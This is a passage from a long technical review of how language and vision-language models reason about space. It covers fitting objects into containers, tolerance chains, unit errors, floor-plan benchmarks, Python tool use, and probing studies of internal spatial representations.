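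The comparison somewhat favors the probe, because it had learned from 800 objects with known answers and the model had not. After fine-tuning on the same 800 objects, the model scored 68.6%, about the same as the probe. This supports the developers' reading, since training the language part alone was enough to make the model use the information. The result doesn't show where inside the language part the problem arises. The probe's maximum score is also unknown, because its score was still rising as the number of training objects grew.

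### Handles and narrow mouths

BedBench objects have clean edges and stand alone in the picture, and comparing sizes under such conditions is no longer hard. In the simulated scenes of *Do Vision-Language Models Have Internal World Models?* (Gao, Pi and colleagues, 2025), leading models of early 2025 compared object sizes correctly in 92 to 100% of cases, against 93% for people. The same group of models scored 70% or less when they had to work out positions from several views, where people scored over 90%.

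Photographs of everyday objects are harder. *SpatiaLab* (Wasi, Faisal and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,400 questions about photographs that show 21 objects on average, more than half of them partly hidden. Some questions are about containment, including one where a jug can't go into a pot because its handle is in the way.

Suppose the body of such a jug is 110 mm wide, the handle sticks out another 45 mm, and the pot's mouth is 140 mm wide. The body alone would go in, but with the handle the jug is 155 mm wide, which is too wide to fit. Similarly, a ball 60 mm wide would have plenty of room in a jar with an inner width of 90 mm, but it can't get past a 50 mm neck. The model has to notice which dimension determines whether the object fits before measuring it can help.

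SpatiaLab's containment questions belong to a category called 3D geometry. On the multiple-choice version of this category, where guessing would score 25%, the best model, o4-mini, scored 51.3% and people scored 93.7%. When models and people had to write their own answers, the best model, GPT-5-mini, scored 45.4% and people scored 73.5%. Another language model graded the written answers, and it agreed with the majority of human graders 88% of the time. People also scored 20 points lower without answer options, so some of the models' drop probably comes from the format.

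These figures are only a rough guide to containment because they cover all 238 questions in the category, including other kinds of problem, such as whether a stack of books would fall over. The models are also from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones have appeared since.

Reasoning mode helped much less here than on BedBench's container task. In the 3D geometry category, it raised Gemini 2.5 Flash from 45.0 to 45.8% on the multiple-choice questions, and the reasoning version of Gemini 2 Flash did nine points worse than the ordinary one. Wasi and colleagues also found that asking models to reason step by step brought little benefit and often lowered accuracy. They think such reasoning amplifies wrong assumptions when a model misreads the scene. This would explain the difference from BedBench, where the prompt gives half of the numbers to compare and the other half are easy to read from the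 picture. In a cluttered photograph, the model has to estimate all of them.

### More than one object

Packing several objects into one container is a different problem, because each placement changes the space left for the next. In *PackLab*, Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a vision-language model on 20,000 simulated packings. The model gets the exact dimensions of the objects still to be packed as text, along with a picture of how full the container is. It places one object at a time, and each object settles in a physics simulation before the next step.

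With four to eight objects, the model packed 99.9% of the total volume. With 19 to 32 objects it packed 68.0%, while a simple rule that puts each object as deep and as low as possible packed 72.0%. The scoring is lenient, since an object counts as packed if its centre ends up inside the container, even if part of it sticks out over the edge.

*PackingGPT* (2026) deals with a more practical version, in which the model has to determine whether a flat-pack furniture order will fit in the customer's car and stay stable on the road. After training on packing sequences that kept the load's centre of mass within limits, the model had a failure rate of 0.67% on a test set for SUVs. The dataset uses real packaging data on each box's dimensions and weight.

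Both packing models were specially trained and worked from stated dimensions, as a designer with a full specification would. A general model given only a photograph of the boxes and the car would first have to estimate those dimensions.

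## Are the mistakes with dimensions arithmetic or geometric?

The two packing models had every dimension they needed, but a model with all the dimensions can still get a length wrong in two ways. It can miscalculate, for instance by writing 85 + 1 = 87, or it can correctly calculate the wrong quantity. The 85.5 mm circuit-board cavity is an example of the second error if the model added the clearance only once. A calculator prevents only the first error, so it helps to test a model with and without one.

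### A chain of seven dimensions

Suppose three parts, each 42.5 mm long, stand in a row between two 3 mm thick walls, with a 2 mm gap between neighbouring parts. The row, including the walls, has to fit into a 138 mm space. Its length is 3 × 42.5 + 2 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 137.5 mm, which leaves 0.5 mm.

The arithmetic is easy. Most of the risk is in choosing which lengths to add and how many of each. If a model counts one gap per part, it gets 139.5 mm and reports that the row doesn't fit. If it leaves out the walls, it gets 131.5 mm and reports 6.5 mm to spare.

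Tolerances add another choice, which is how to combine them. If each of the seven dimensions may deviate by 0.2 mm, the row could in the worst case be 7 × 0.2 = 1.4 mm longer than nominal, or 138.9 mm in total, and it would not fit. All seven dimensions will rarely reach their upper limit together, so engineers also use the root-sum-square estimate, which squares the tolerances, adds them and takes the square root. Here it gives √(7 × 0.2²), or about 0.53 mm. The row could then reach 138.03 mm, which is still slightly too long.

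The estimate depends on assumptions that *A statistical approach for robust tolerance design* (Diet, Couellan and colleagues, 2019) sets out for aircraft assembly. The parts must vary independently, centre on their stated size and follow a normal distribution, with the tolerance at three standard deviations. Under those assumptions only about 0.2% of rows would exceed 138 mm. But a designer has no measurements before production starts, so Diet and colleagues prefer to assume that sizes spread evenly over the permitted range. This makes the estimate √3 times larger, about 0.92 mm, and roughly 5% of rows would be too long. The parts may also not vary independently. If one printer makes the three parts and both walls each 0.1 mm too thick, the row grows by 0.5 mm and uses up the whole margin, although every piece is well within its tolerance.

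The answer to "does it fit?" can be "no", "almost always" or "19 times out of 20", all from correct arithmetic. The choice depends on how serious a misfit would be, which the numbers don't include.

Timmins (2026), in *Introduction to the Mechanical Design of Accelerators*, describes the same problem in a real assembly for an accelerator at CERN. One distance had to be 10 mm with a tolerance of 0.5 mm, but the tolerances of the parts added up to 0.61 mm. Timmins lists using fewer parts, tightening the tolerances or adding an adjustment mechanism as remedies, and considers using fewer parts generally the most cost-effective. In the row of parts, each of the seven dimensions would need a tolerance of about 0.07 mm to guarantee the fit. If each tolerance were 0.2 mm, the chain could have only two dimensions.

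Once somebody has written down the right terms, software can check them. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026), which describes an agent that designs robots, gives such a formula for small screws of the M2 size, nominally 2 mm across. With d_h for the diameter of the hole and d_s for that of the screw, the clearance left around the screw in the worst case is

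(d_h − 0.2 − d_s − 0.05) / 2 − 0.2 − 0.1

and it must stay above zero. The 0.2 and 0.05 in the brackets allow for a hole printed too small and a screw made too thick. The last two terms allow for a hole in the wrong place and a part mounted slightly off. For a 2 mm screw, the hole has to be wider than 2.85 mm. The rule of thumb from Hubs, 0.25 mm of extra diameter, gives 2.25 mm, which covers the errors in size and leaves nothing for the errors in position.

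Evidence on how models handle such chains is thin. In *Tolerance Stack Up Analysis*, the newsletter author lanchors asked ChatGPT and Gemini for the length and tolerance of a pin through a linkage. The link is 38.100 mm thick with a tolerance of 0.127 mm, and the gap must stay between 0.102 and 1.270 mm. The permitted gap is therefore 0.686 ± 0.584 mm, so the pin must be 38.100 + 0.686 = 38.786 mm long. Its tolerance is 0.584 − 0.127 = 0.457 mm, because the link's tolerance takes up part of the permitted variation. Adding the two tolerances instead would give 0.711 mm and allow a pin shorter than the thickest link. ChatGPT needed two rounds of correction to solve the problem and Gemini needed one. The post doesn't give the model versions or describe the mistakes, so this evidence is anecdotal.

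### Units and rounding

A model can also get the digits right but the order of magnitude wrong. *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (2026) tested whether models give the same answer when the same quantity appears in a different form. On 1,000 unit-conversion questions, Mistral Small 4 scored 69.9%, even after allowing for formatting differences. Of its 301 errors, 265 were off by an exact power of ten: 96 by a factor of 10, 70 by 100 and 99 by 1,000. The paper suggests that the model kept the number from the smaller unit when it should have converted to the larger one, as if 1250 mm became 1250 m. Checking whether the result is a plausible size would easily catch such errors.

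Scoring can create apparent mistakes. In the same study, gpt-oss-20B scored 1.7% on questions that used scientific notation under strict scoring, and 98.8% once the scorer recognised the way the model wrote its numbers.

Unit errors also tend to go unnoticed in longer calculations. *Fragile Thoughts*, a study from March 2026, planted errors in the intermediate steps of solutions and had models continue from there. Models often checked their work or went back after a mathematical mistake, but they often continued past a unit error without flagging it. GPT-4o mini, for example, accepted one wrong intermediate value, converted it further and reported 9,600 seconds. Larger models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 were mostly unaffected. The result is less clear because many of the questions didn't say which unit the answer should have.

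Calculation errors were still common in late 2025. Herambourg, Siuda and Smietanska (2025), who work for a company that runs online calculators, gave 500 everyday problems from finance, physics, health and other fields to five systems, including ChatGPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The systems got 45 to 63% right. Rounding accounted for 35% of the errors and calculation mistakes for 33%.

### Overlapping areas

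Adding areas can lead to a mistake that has no counterpart in a simple chain of lengths. Suppose a desk covers 3 square metres of floor and a cabinet partly underneath it covers 2, with an overlap of 1. Their union, the area covered by at least one of them, is 3 + 2 − 1 = 4 square metres. A model that adds the two areas gets 5 because it counts the overlap twice.

In a room of 12 square metres, the correct free area is 8 square metres, but the mistaken answer is 7. The arithmetic behind the 7 is correct, so a calculator would give the same answer.

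### Rooms as lists of coordinates

The most thorough test of these mistakes is *FloorplanQA* (Rodionov, Eldesokey et al., 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. It gave models the layouts of 2,000 furnished rooms as structured text, with coordinates in metres for the room and every object in it. Gemini 2.5 Pro generated 1,800 of the layouts, 600 each of kitchens, bedrooms and living rooms. These are the layouts that remained after a program discarded about a third of its attempts. The other 200, called real rooms below, come from three-dimensional scenes that people built from real floor plans.

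An example in the conference slides for *FloorplanQA* shows a 4 by 6 m room. A sofa occupies the rectangle from (0.3, 4.0) to (2.8, 5.0), and a table occupies the one from (1.2, 2.0) to (2.8, 3.2). Their centres, at (1.55, 4.5) and (2.0, 2.6), are 1.95 m apart. The sofa can slide 0.8 m towards the table before they touch. A 2.5 by 1 m chest fits easily in the empty 4 by 2 m strip below the table. That strip may be the largest empty rectangle in the room, but a model has to rule out any larger ones, including tilted ones.

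Each room has eight questions, one of each type. The table shows the percentage of each type that gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, answered correctly. This model had the highest overall score, 75.5%.

| Question | Generated rooms | Real rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Pair distance: how far apart are the centres of two objects? | 99.4 | 78.5 |
| View angle: in which direction does one object lie from another? | 98.0 | 74.0 |
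| Placement: can an object of a given size go into the room? | 88.2 | 85.0 |
| Visibility: which objects lie on the line between two others? | 93.6 | 70.0 |
| Repositioning: how far can an object slide before it touches something? | 86.2 | 60.5 |
| Free space: how much floor is unoccupied? | 89.9 | 31.0 |
| Max box: how large is the largest empty rectangle? | 40.4 | 9.5 |
| Shortest path: which route between two objects stays 15 cm clear of the rest? | 62.7 | 33.5 |

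A program computed the correct answers from the coordinates. Numerical answers had to be within 2% of the correct value, or 5% for free space, and lists had to match exactly. The table counts a route as correct if it keeps enough distance from the furniture. Rodionov and colleagues also checked whether the route stayed within 0.6 m of the shortest one. Adding that requirement lowers gpt-oss-120b's score in real rooms from 33.5% to 26.5%.

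The errors cluster near zero with a long, thin tail, so most answers are either nearly exact or clearly wrong. Raising the limit on numerical error from 0.5% to 5% improved scores gradually and left the ranking of the models unchanged. By contrast, on *QCBench*, a 2025 test of quantitative chemistry, the best models, o3 and Grok 4, went from just over 40% at the strictest limit to more than 80% at the loosest, which suggests that many of their answers were roughly right.

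FloorplanQA tested 15 models from 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, all working unaided. Their average accuracy on distances and angles was 89% in generated rooms and 46% in real ones. On the three questions that check a constraint (placement, visibility and repositioning), it was 72% in generated rooms and 46% in real ones. On free space, the largest rectangle and the shortest path, which require a union or a search, it was 35% in generated rooms and 12% in real ones.

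### Why real rooms are harder

In the generated rooms, every object is a rectangle parallel to the walls, and its centre is the average of its four corners. Objects in the real rooms have irregular outlines, and each real layout has about 152 corners, compared with 41 to 47 in a generated one. The average of the corners of an irregular outline is usually not its centre, or centroid. An L-shaped sofa with corners at (0, 0), (3, 0), (3, 1), (1, 1), (1, 2) and (0, 2), in metres, has its centroid at (1.25, 0.75), but its corners average (1.33, 1.00). The difference is 26 cm, far more than the 2% limit allows over the length of a room. The shoelace formula gives the correct centroid by multiplying and adding the coordinates of neighbouring corners around the outline.

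Using the average would give the wrong quantity, but the models mostly knew the formula. Rodionov and colleagues found that almost all wrong distances came from slips in the formula's sums and divisions, and almost none from the step that computes the distance. They partly attribute the drop in performance in real rooms to objects with many corners, although the number of corners made no difference to this error in the examples they analyzed.

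Part of the drop comes from the test conditions. The test limited answers to 8,192 or 12,288 tokens, depending on the model, and models that write out long reasoning often ran out. On distances in real rooms, Gemini 2.5 Flash hit the limit in 86.5% of cases and scored 12.5%, but 92.6% of its finished answers were right. GPT-5-mini scored 32.5% overall and 98.5% on finished answers. Finished answers probably belong to the easier rooms, so each model's true ability lies between its two scores. Claude Sonnet 4 never reached the limit on these questions and fell only from about 100% to 88%. GPT-4.1 rarely reached it but fell from 96% to 56%.

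### Sums in place of unions

The wrong-quantity error is clearest in the free-space results. Kitchens contain few overlapping objects, about one pair for every two rooms, so the sum of the objects' areas usually equals the area of their union. Bedrooms and living rooms have more overlaps, such as a lamp on a nightstand or a television on its stand. Claude Sonnet 4 got the free space right in 97.8% of kitchens, 2.7% of bedrooms and 0.2% of living rooms. The reasoning version of Qwen3-30B scored 97.0%, 1.2% and 0.0%, and it hit the token limit in only 2 or 3% of cases.

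Weak arithmetic can't explain this, because a living room has only one more object than a kitchen on average, and all the objects are rectangles. A model that almost always adds up ten rectangles correctly can also add up twelve.

Some of these failures may come from the prompt's wording, though. The reference answer merges all objects in the room, but the prompt doesn't say whether a rug counts as occupied floor. Rugs are common in the generated bedrooms and living rooms, and including them raises the average number of overlapping pairs from under two to more than six. A model that treats rugs as free floor would get no credit for a sensible answer.

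Stronger reasoning helped a great deal on this question. In living rooms, gpt-oss-120b scored 83.3% and GPT-5-mini 78.5% without tools, while GPT-5 scored 47.0%. Models can therefore form unions unaided, at least when the objects are rectangles. In real rooms, where overlapping objects have irregular outlines, gpt-oss-120b scored 31.0%, and the highest score was Claude Sonnet 4's 35.0%.

### Swapped names

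In another experiment, Rodionov and colleagues tested whether models rely on objects' names. They swapped the names in the real rooms, so that a bed might be labeled "chair", but left every coordinate unchanged. A model that uses only the coordinates should score the same as before. On angles and lines of sight, the scores of the three models tested rose or fell by at most 7.5 points. On repositioning, gpt-oss-120b fell from 60.5% to 40.0%. Rodionov and colleagues suspect that a model asked to move the "sofa" sometimes looks for the object that resembles a sofa instead of the one labeled "sofa".

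The evidence for this comes mainly from gpt-oss-120b. Its fall is too large to dismiss, since its score dropped only 1.5 points when the researchers merely asked about different objects. gpt-oss-20b fell from 40 to 28%, but its score had risen from 40 to 50% when only the objects changed, so changes of this size can come from the choice of questions. Qwen3-235B barely changed, from 39 to 37%.

### GPT-4.1 with a Python interpreter

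To separate arithmetic errors from geometric ones, Rodionov and colleagues let GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, write and run Python code. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with and without code. Each percentage covers 200 rooms, with one question per room.

| Question | Real, unaided | Real, with Python | Generated, unaided | Generated, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair distance | 56 | 99 | 95.5 | 99.5 |
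| View angle | 55 | 96 | 92 | 99 |
| Visibility | 46.5 | 86.5 | 80 | 89 |
| Repositioning | 47 | 83.5 | 56.5 | 48 |
| Placement | 64.5 | 95 | 65 | 92.5 |
| Free space | 16 | 44 | 41 | 28.5 |
| Max box | 7.5 | 3 | 12 | 11.5 |
| Shortest path | 25 | 12.5 | 51 | 34 |

The errors in distances and angles came almost entirely from calculation. GPT-4.1 set up the right calculations, and with Python it got the correct results in nearly every room.

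Placement is different because the task is to decide whether any position at any angle works. Guessing would score 50%, so the unaided score of 64.5% was not far above chance. Code can try thousands of positions, which a model writing out its steps can't do. The jump to 95% therefore comes from search as well as better arithmetic, and the slides' summary that tools fix arithmetic but not logic is too simple.

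In real rooms, GPT-4.1 was worse at finding the largest rectangle and the shortest path with Python than without it. Its correct answers fell from 15 to 6 for the rectangle and from 50 to 25 for the path, where the larger counts make the result more reliable. The code ran but used the wrong method. In one bedroom, it searched too coarsely and returned a tilted rectangle of 5.57 square metres, although one of 7.57 square metres would have fit.

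The slides and the paper conflict on repositioning. The slides list it among the tasks that got worse in real rooms, from 57 to 48%. The paper's full results give those figures for generated rooms and show the score in real rooms rising from 47 to 83.5%. GPT-4.1 mini's score also rose in real rooms, from 40.5 to 68%, and fell in generated ones, from 70 to 59.5%.

One of the published failures suggests why. A dishwasher could slide 1.96 m, but GPT-4.1's code returned 0 because the dishwasher was already touching something and the code treated contact as a collision. The calculation was again correct, but it tested for contact when the question was when two objects start to overlap. In generated rooms, furniture often stands exactly against a wall or another object. Exact contact is probably rarer in the real rooms, which have irregular outlines, so the faulty code would do less damage there.

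The free-space results fit the same pattern. Python helped in real rooms, where the areas are hard to compute, and lowered the score in generated rooms, where the main difficulty is deciding what to count.

Rodionov and colleagues also tried adding a picture of the floor plan to the coordinates. In real rooms, this raised GPT-4.1's score on distances from 56% to 60.5% but lowered its score on visibility from 46.5% to 36.5%. Models did much worse with only the picture than with any version that included coordinates, which agrees with what Dan found in CueClash.

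### What the older result still shows

FloorplanQA tests no model newer than GPT-5, from August 2025, and only GPT-4.1 and its smaller version could use Python. The gains from Python should carry over to later models, which write better code, but the losses probably won't. Mistaking contact for overlap and searching too coarsely are programming errors, and an agent that first tests its code on a simple case would catch many of them, so GPT-4.1's score of 12.5% on the shortest-path task is a poor guide to what an agent of late 2026 can do with a layout.

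Newer models affect the unaided results differently, because those results measure what a model does when nothing prompts it to run code. Some 2025 models already got most of the unions right without help, so summing areas is a tendency of particular models rather than a fixed limit of the technology.

Newer tests ask harder questions. *SofaSpace* (November 2026) tests GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Gemini 4 Argon and others on continuous motion and the construction of layouts. The models receive pictures, so a wrong answer may come from misreading the scene as well as from the geometry. To check the answers, the benchmark's software had to search for a complete motion through a layout. On layouts the models produced where a motion was known to exist, it found one in 925 of 942 cases.

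## Does a language model keep an internal representation of space?

In their survey, Liu and colleagues argue that language models have no internal map of space. Test scores can't settle this, because a model may have a good map but use it badly, or have no map and calculate the right answer. Researchers therefore examine the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes for every token. Each layer computes new lists from the previous layer's, and the last layer's output determines the next token.

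### How researchers probe a model

To find out whether a model keeps track of an object's position, a researcher can run it on thousands of descriptions, record the true position in each, and save the activations of one layer. The researcher then trains a probe to predict the positions from the activations. Most probes are linear, meaning they multiply each activation by a weight and add up the products. Training chooses the weights that bring these sums closest to the true positions. The researcher tests the probe on new descriptions and repeats the procedure for the other layers.

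The usual score, R², compares the probe's squared errors with those from always guessing the average position. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe no better than guessing the average scores 0. Middling scores can make a probe look more accurate than it is. At an R² of 0.4, the typical error is only about a fifth smaller than from guessing the average, while at 0.91 it is 70% smaller.

A probe has thousands of weights, so it can learn things the model never represented. One control is to shuffle the labels, so that each description gets another description's position. A probe that still scores well is fitting noise. Another control is to leave a whole group of cases out of training, such as all the cities in one country.

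Even a well-controlled probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. To test for use, researchers change the activations and see whether the output changes. In activation patching, they run the model on two versions of a scene, such as one with the cup left of the book and one with it on the right, and copy some activations from one run into the other. If the answer flips, the model uses the information in those activations. Researchers can also push activations in a chosen direction (steering) or delete part of them (ablation).

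### From maps of cities to positions in a scene

The best-known result of this kind comes from Gurnee and Tegmark's *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), which ran the names of 39,585 places around the world through the Llama-2 models and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude. For the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, the probes reached an R² of 0.91. R² was 0.86 for places in the United States but only 0.36 for places in New York City, most of which are more obscure.

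A probe could get a high score from country names alone, by putting every city at the centre of its country. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore left one country at a time out of the probe's training data. On a measure where 0 is perfect and random guessing gives 0.5, the error rose from 0.07 to 0.16. The probe put the missing countries in roughly the right direction from the others but not in the right place. They consider this weak evidence for a real map.

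Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, traced such maps to how often words appear near each other. They found the maps even in simple word-embedding models, which learn only from these frequencies. Their theory assumes that when two words name places, months or years, this frequency depends only on the distance between them in space or time. They prove that the model then represents each position as a set of waves, with long waves giving the rough position and shorter ones adding detail.

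The shorter waves are also weaker. For months, the strength of the n-th wave is proportional to 1/√(1 + (πσn)²), where σ describes how quickly the frequency falls with distance. If σ is 1, the fifth wave is only about a fifth as strong as the first. A map of this kind therefore captures rough positions better than exact ones. The theory also predicts that quantities that wrap around form loops, and *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) reports signs of such a loop for longitude.

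Design requires a model to represent new arrangements, which is harder than recalling where Paris is. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (Tehenan, Moya and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama-3.2-3B on sentences such as "The cup is above the table." Linear probes recovered the relation almost perfectly, and after the researchers reduced the activations to a few dimensions, "above" and "below" pointed in nearly opposite directions. Steering the model towards a chosen relation changed its answer to match in 74% of cases. This worked every time for "above", "below" and "left", but only 5% of the time for "behind".

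This evidence is weaker than it seems because each sentence contains the relation word. The probe may have detected only that word, and steering may have made the model repeat it. Tehenan and colleagues also did not study distances or rotation.

Song, Paperno and Gatt (2026), in *Who Is Left of Whom?*, come closer to showing that models use positions. They tested scenes with two or three objects, shown as a picture or described in text, and labeled each object by its position in the scene, regardless of when the text mentions it. Their probes beat the shuffled-label control. They then swapped two objects and copied back the original activations for the objects' names in the description. This restored the original answer in up to 95% of cases for vision-language models and 73% for the text-only models these are built on.

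The positions in this study are coarse, such as left, middle and right, and the models don't always use them consistently. On photographs, LLaVA-1.6-Mistral answered 88.9% of the questions correctly, but it correctly answered both the original question and the one with the objects swapped only 78.3% of the time.

### Measuring a line of text

Models can also learn to measure. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model has to judge whether the next word fits, which is a spatial problem in one dimension. In their example, lines hold at most 50 characters and the current line has reached 42. Adding a space and "tin" would bring it to 46, which fits, but adding a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51.

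The model receives only tokens, so it has to learn how many characters each one contains. To decide whether to break a line, it adds up these lengths to get its position, compares that with the width of earlier lines, and checks whether the next word fits in the remaining space. A linear probe on an early layer predicted the position with an R² of 0.985. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the stored count with a different one, the model changed its decision about the line break, so it uses the count. The count is approximate, since another set of probes was typically off by 5 characters.

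This counts against the claim that language models can't represent quantities. But fixed-width text is common in training data, and predicting its line breaks badly increases a model's training loss. Clearances between parts appear much less often in text.

### Relations, headings and coordinates

*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (An, Yang and colleagues, March 2026) tested spatial reasoning more directly. The study gave Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B three kinds of text problem, each with four answer options. The models had to answer with a single letter, without written reasoning.

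- **Relations.** D is behind C, B is left of A, C is behind B, and E is right of D. Where is E relative to A? The left and right steps cancel out, so E is directly behind A.
- **Heading.** You face north, then turn right, left, around and right again. You now face west.
- **Coordinate programs.** You start at (0, 0, 0) and carry out a list of moves, rotations, reflections and changes of scale. Where do you end up?

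For each task, An and colleagues trained linear probes on every layer with 2,000 examples and tested them on 200 others. The table shows the English results for the instruction-tuned versions of the models. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

| Task | Qwen2.5-7B: correct (%) | Qwen2.5-7B: best probe R² | Llama-3-8B: correct (%) | Llama-3-8B: best probe R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relations | 49 | 0.37 | 4 | 0.38 |
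| Heading | 28 | −0.01 | 2 | −0.01 |
| Coordinate programs | 62 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.39 |

Heading stood out because Qwen's answers were close to guessing and the probes couldn't recover the heading from any layer. Qwen's wrong answers tended to be common directions such as north and east. On spatial relations, accuracy fell sharply for medium-length chains and partly recovered for longer ones, a pattern An and colleagues attribute to crude rules of thumb. The wrong answers often got only one axis right.

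Qwen did best on coordinate programs. An and colleagues think this partly reflects skill with numbers. They report that many of the remaining errors were purely arithmetic, but they don't give the share. One of their example questions is also faulty, because reflecting the point "across the z-axis", taken literally, leads to (−2, −3, 1), which isn't among the options.

Llama scored far below chance, so it probably failed to return a letter. Probes of Llama did as well as probes of Qwen, which shows that a model can represent spatial information internally and still make little use of it when answering.

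To test whether Qwen uses this spatial information, An and colleagues patched its activations on the coordinate programs. This shifted Qwen's answers, most strongly at layers 14 to 18 of 28. The probes' scores also peaked in the middle layers and fell towards the end, and An and colleagues conclude that the spatial information is fleeting and poorly connected to the answer. But the last layers only have to produce a letter, so they may no longer need the position. Song and colleagues found a similar progression from objects to answer in models that answered correctly.

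The paper reports two different peak R² values for coordinate programs, about 0.25 in the text and 0.40 in the table. The heading result applies only to linear probes. A model could store a heading in a form they can't read, although Qwen's near-random answers make this unlikely.

Changes of viewpoint are hard for larger models too. Pan, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?*, tested thirteen models on descriptions of household scenes. In English, DeepSeek-V4-Flash correctly answered about 89% of questions about simple facts about objects, but about 23% of those about viewpoint and direction. People who took a small version of the test scored 0% on the viewpoint questions in all eight languages. Pan and colleagues conclude that the difficulty comes from keeping a scene in mind from text alone, so poor scores on these questions don't show a deficit specific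 to language models.

### Geometry meant to be seen

A model with a sense of geometry should be able to answer simple geometric questions immediately. *NoReGeo* (Abdullaeva, Vasiliuk and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a benchmark of 2,500 problems in 25 categories, such as whether three points lie on a line, which of two triangles is larger, or where two lines cross. Each problem comes as text with coordinates, as a picture of the points alone, and as a picture of the full figure. The software makes models answer directly in a fixed format.

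Abdullaeva and colleagues tested more than 45 models, and the strongest were from the GPT-4.1 family. On the multiple-choice problems, the best commercial model scored about 65% and the best open model about 55%. People scored about 74.5% on pictures of the points alone.

Some of the problems are hard to solve by eye. In one example, one line passes through (2, 1) and (3, 0) and another through (−8, −1) and (9, 0). Their equations are x + y = 3 and y = (x − 9)/17, so they cross at about (3.33, −0.33). People got none of the problems in this category right, even though answers within 0.5 counted as correct. InternVL2.5-8B, a small open model, got 61%.

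Some models did much better with the full figure. Qwen2.5-VL-7B went from 51% to 100% at judging whether points lie on a line. No one tested people on the full figures, so the benchmark can't show how people and models compare on them. Two different models have identical scores in all 13 columns, so the published results also contain at least one copying error.

The benchmark therefore shows that models in 2025 were poor at immediate geometric judgements, especially without a drawn figure, but it doesn't show what models can do when they write out their steps.

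### Split digits

One explanation for these weaknesses is that tokenizers break up numbers, but numbers kept whole are harder to produce. Baeumel and colleagues point out that a random guess at a three-digit result has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right if the result is one token, but a 1 in 10 chance at each step if the model writes it digit by digit. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* reports that models with single-digit tokens were consistently better at arithmetic in controlled experiments.

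Splitting numbers into smaller tokens can help a model learn their properties. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) describes models trained to add six-digit numbers. A model learned regularities such as whether a number is even when the numbers were split into groups of three digits, but learned no such regularities when most of them were single tokens.

The study by An and colleagues roughly tests how much tokenization affects spatial representation, because Llama-3 keeps short numbers whole and Qwen splits them. Probes of the two models scored almost the same on all three tasks, although the models should represent positions differently if tokenization were the main problem. Both failed the heading task, which contains no numbers. Tokenization probably causes some of the errors in long calculations, but it can't explain why a model loses track of a direction.

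### Text that names relations but seldom measures them

Liu and colleagues think models lack metric precision because of how they learn spatial words from text, but the survey doesn't test this argument.

The work of Karkada and colleagues contradicts part of it, since word statistics alone can produce a map. But such a map needs names that often occur together, at rates that reflect distance, which is true of cities but not of the parts of a new bracket. Claude 3.5 Haiku's line counter suggests the same conclusion, because the model learned to measure where measuring helped it predict the next token.

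Training on images has a similar weakness. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) found that a model can get better at predicting the text that goes with images without using the images. The models learned almost nothing from the layout of images at first, and what they learned from it grew slowly with training. On five of six types of image, larger models didn't learn more from layout than smaller ones.

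These results fit this explanation better than the token-based one, but none of them tests it directly. A direct test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one on text with many more measurements, and compare how they represent distance.

### Image features that go unused

Information from a picture may reach the model but go unused. In BedBench, for example, a probe recovered colour counts far more often than the model itself did. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) also describes cases where the visual information is already present inside the model.

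Abdullaeva and colleagues add evidence from geometry. They trained linear probes on CLIP, a widely used image encoder, for eight yes-or-no tasks with 10,000 pictures each. The probes got 92.6% right on full figures without any change to the encoder, so it had already captured most of what the tasks required. The researchers conclude that current models fail to use geometric information available to them.

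This holds only for full figures. On pictures of points alone, the probes scored 72.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. Retraining the encoder on such pictures raised the score to 83.9%. Probes trained on full figures did little better than chance on the points, which suggests that CLIP relies on the overall shape and captures exact positions less well. For a technical drawing, where a hole may be 3.5 mm from an edge, the missing detail could matter as much as the unused information.

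The two causes can occur together, but they need different remedies. Training the language part further can teach a model to use what the encoder supplies, but it can't recover details the encoder has lost.

### Typical arrangements

A model may also answer from memory instead of using the input it is given. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) tested models on classic visual illusions and on altered versions in which the correct answer changes. Many models gave the same answer to both. Such a model would still answer that the two lines in a famous illusion are equally long after someone had lengthened one of them.

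Rodionov and colleagues found a similar effect without pictures. Swapping the names of furniture lowered gpt-oss-120b's score on sliding objects but hardly affected Qwen3-235B's. Qwen's preference for north and east in the heading task may have the same cause.

In design, this habit could produce the centred screw posts in the circuit-board case. The evidence shows that some models have the habit, but not how often it causes design errors. The paper on illusions lists other possible reasons for its results, including low image resolution.

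### Calculation in place of a map

A model may not need an internal map if it can write down positions and calculate with them. In the heading task, it can count a right turn as 1, a left turn as −1 and a turn around as 2. The four turns in the example add up to 1 − 1 + 2 + 1 = 3, and three quarter turns clockwise from north lead to west. An and colleagues allowed only one letter as the answer, so their models could not write out this calculation, which may be why they did so badly. By comparison, GPT-5.4 tracked turns and moves almost perfectly over up to 200 actions in SnorkelSpatial.

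The best evidence for this view comes from a task that psychologists had thought people could solve only with mental images. McCarty and Morales (2025), in *Artificial Phantasia*, asked models and 100 people to imagine a series of steps and name the result. In the classic example, turning a capital D 90 degrees to the left and attaching a J to the bottom makes an umbrella. Most of the 60 items were new, so models couldn't have memorised those.

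People averaged 2.85 out of 5, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 3.65 and GPT-5 scored 3.35. GPT-5's score fell to 2.97, 2.53 and 2.04 as McCarty and Morales reduced its reasoning effort from high to medium, low and minimal. Letting o3 generate pictures while it reasoned lowered its score from 3.13 to 2.77. This suggests that written reasoning accounted for much of the models' performance and that pictures weren't necessary.

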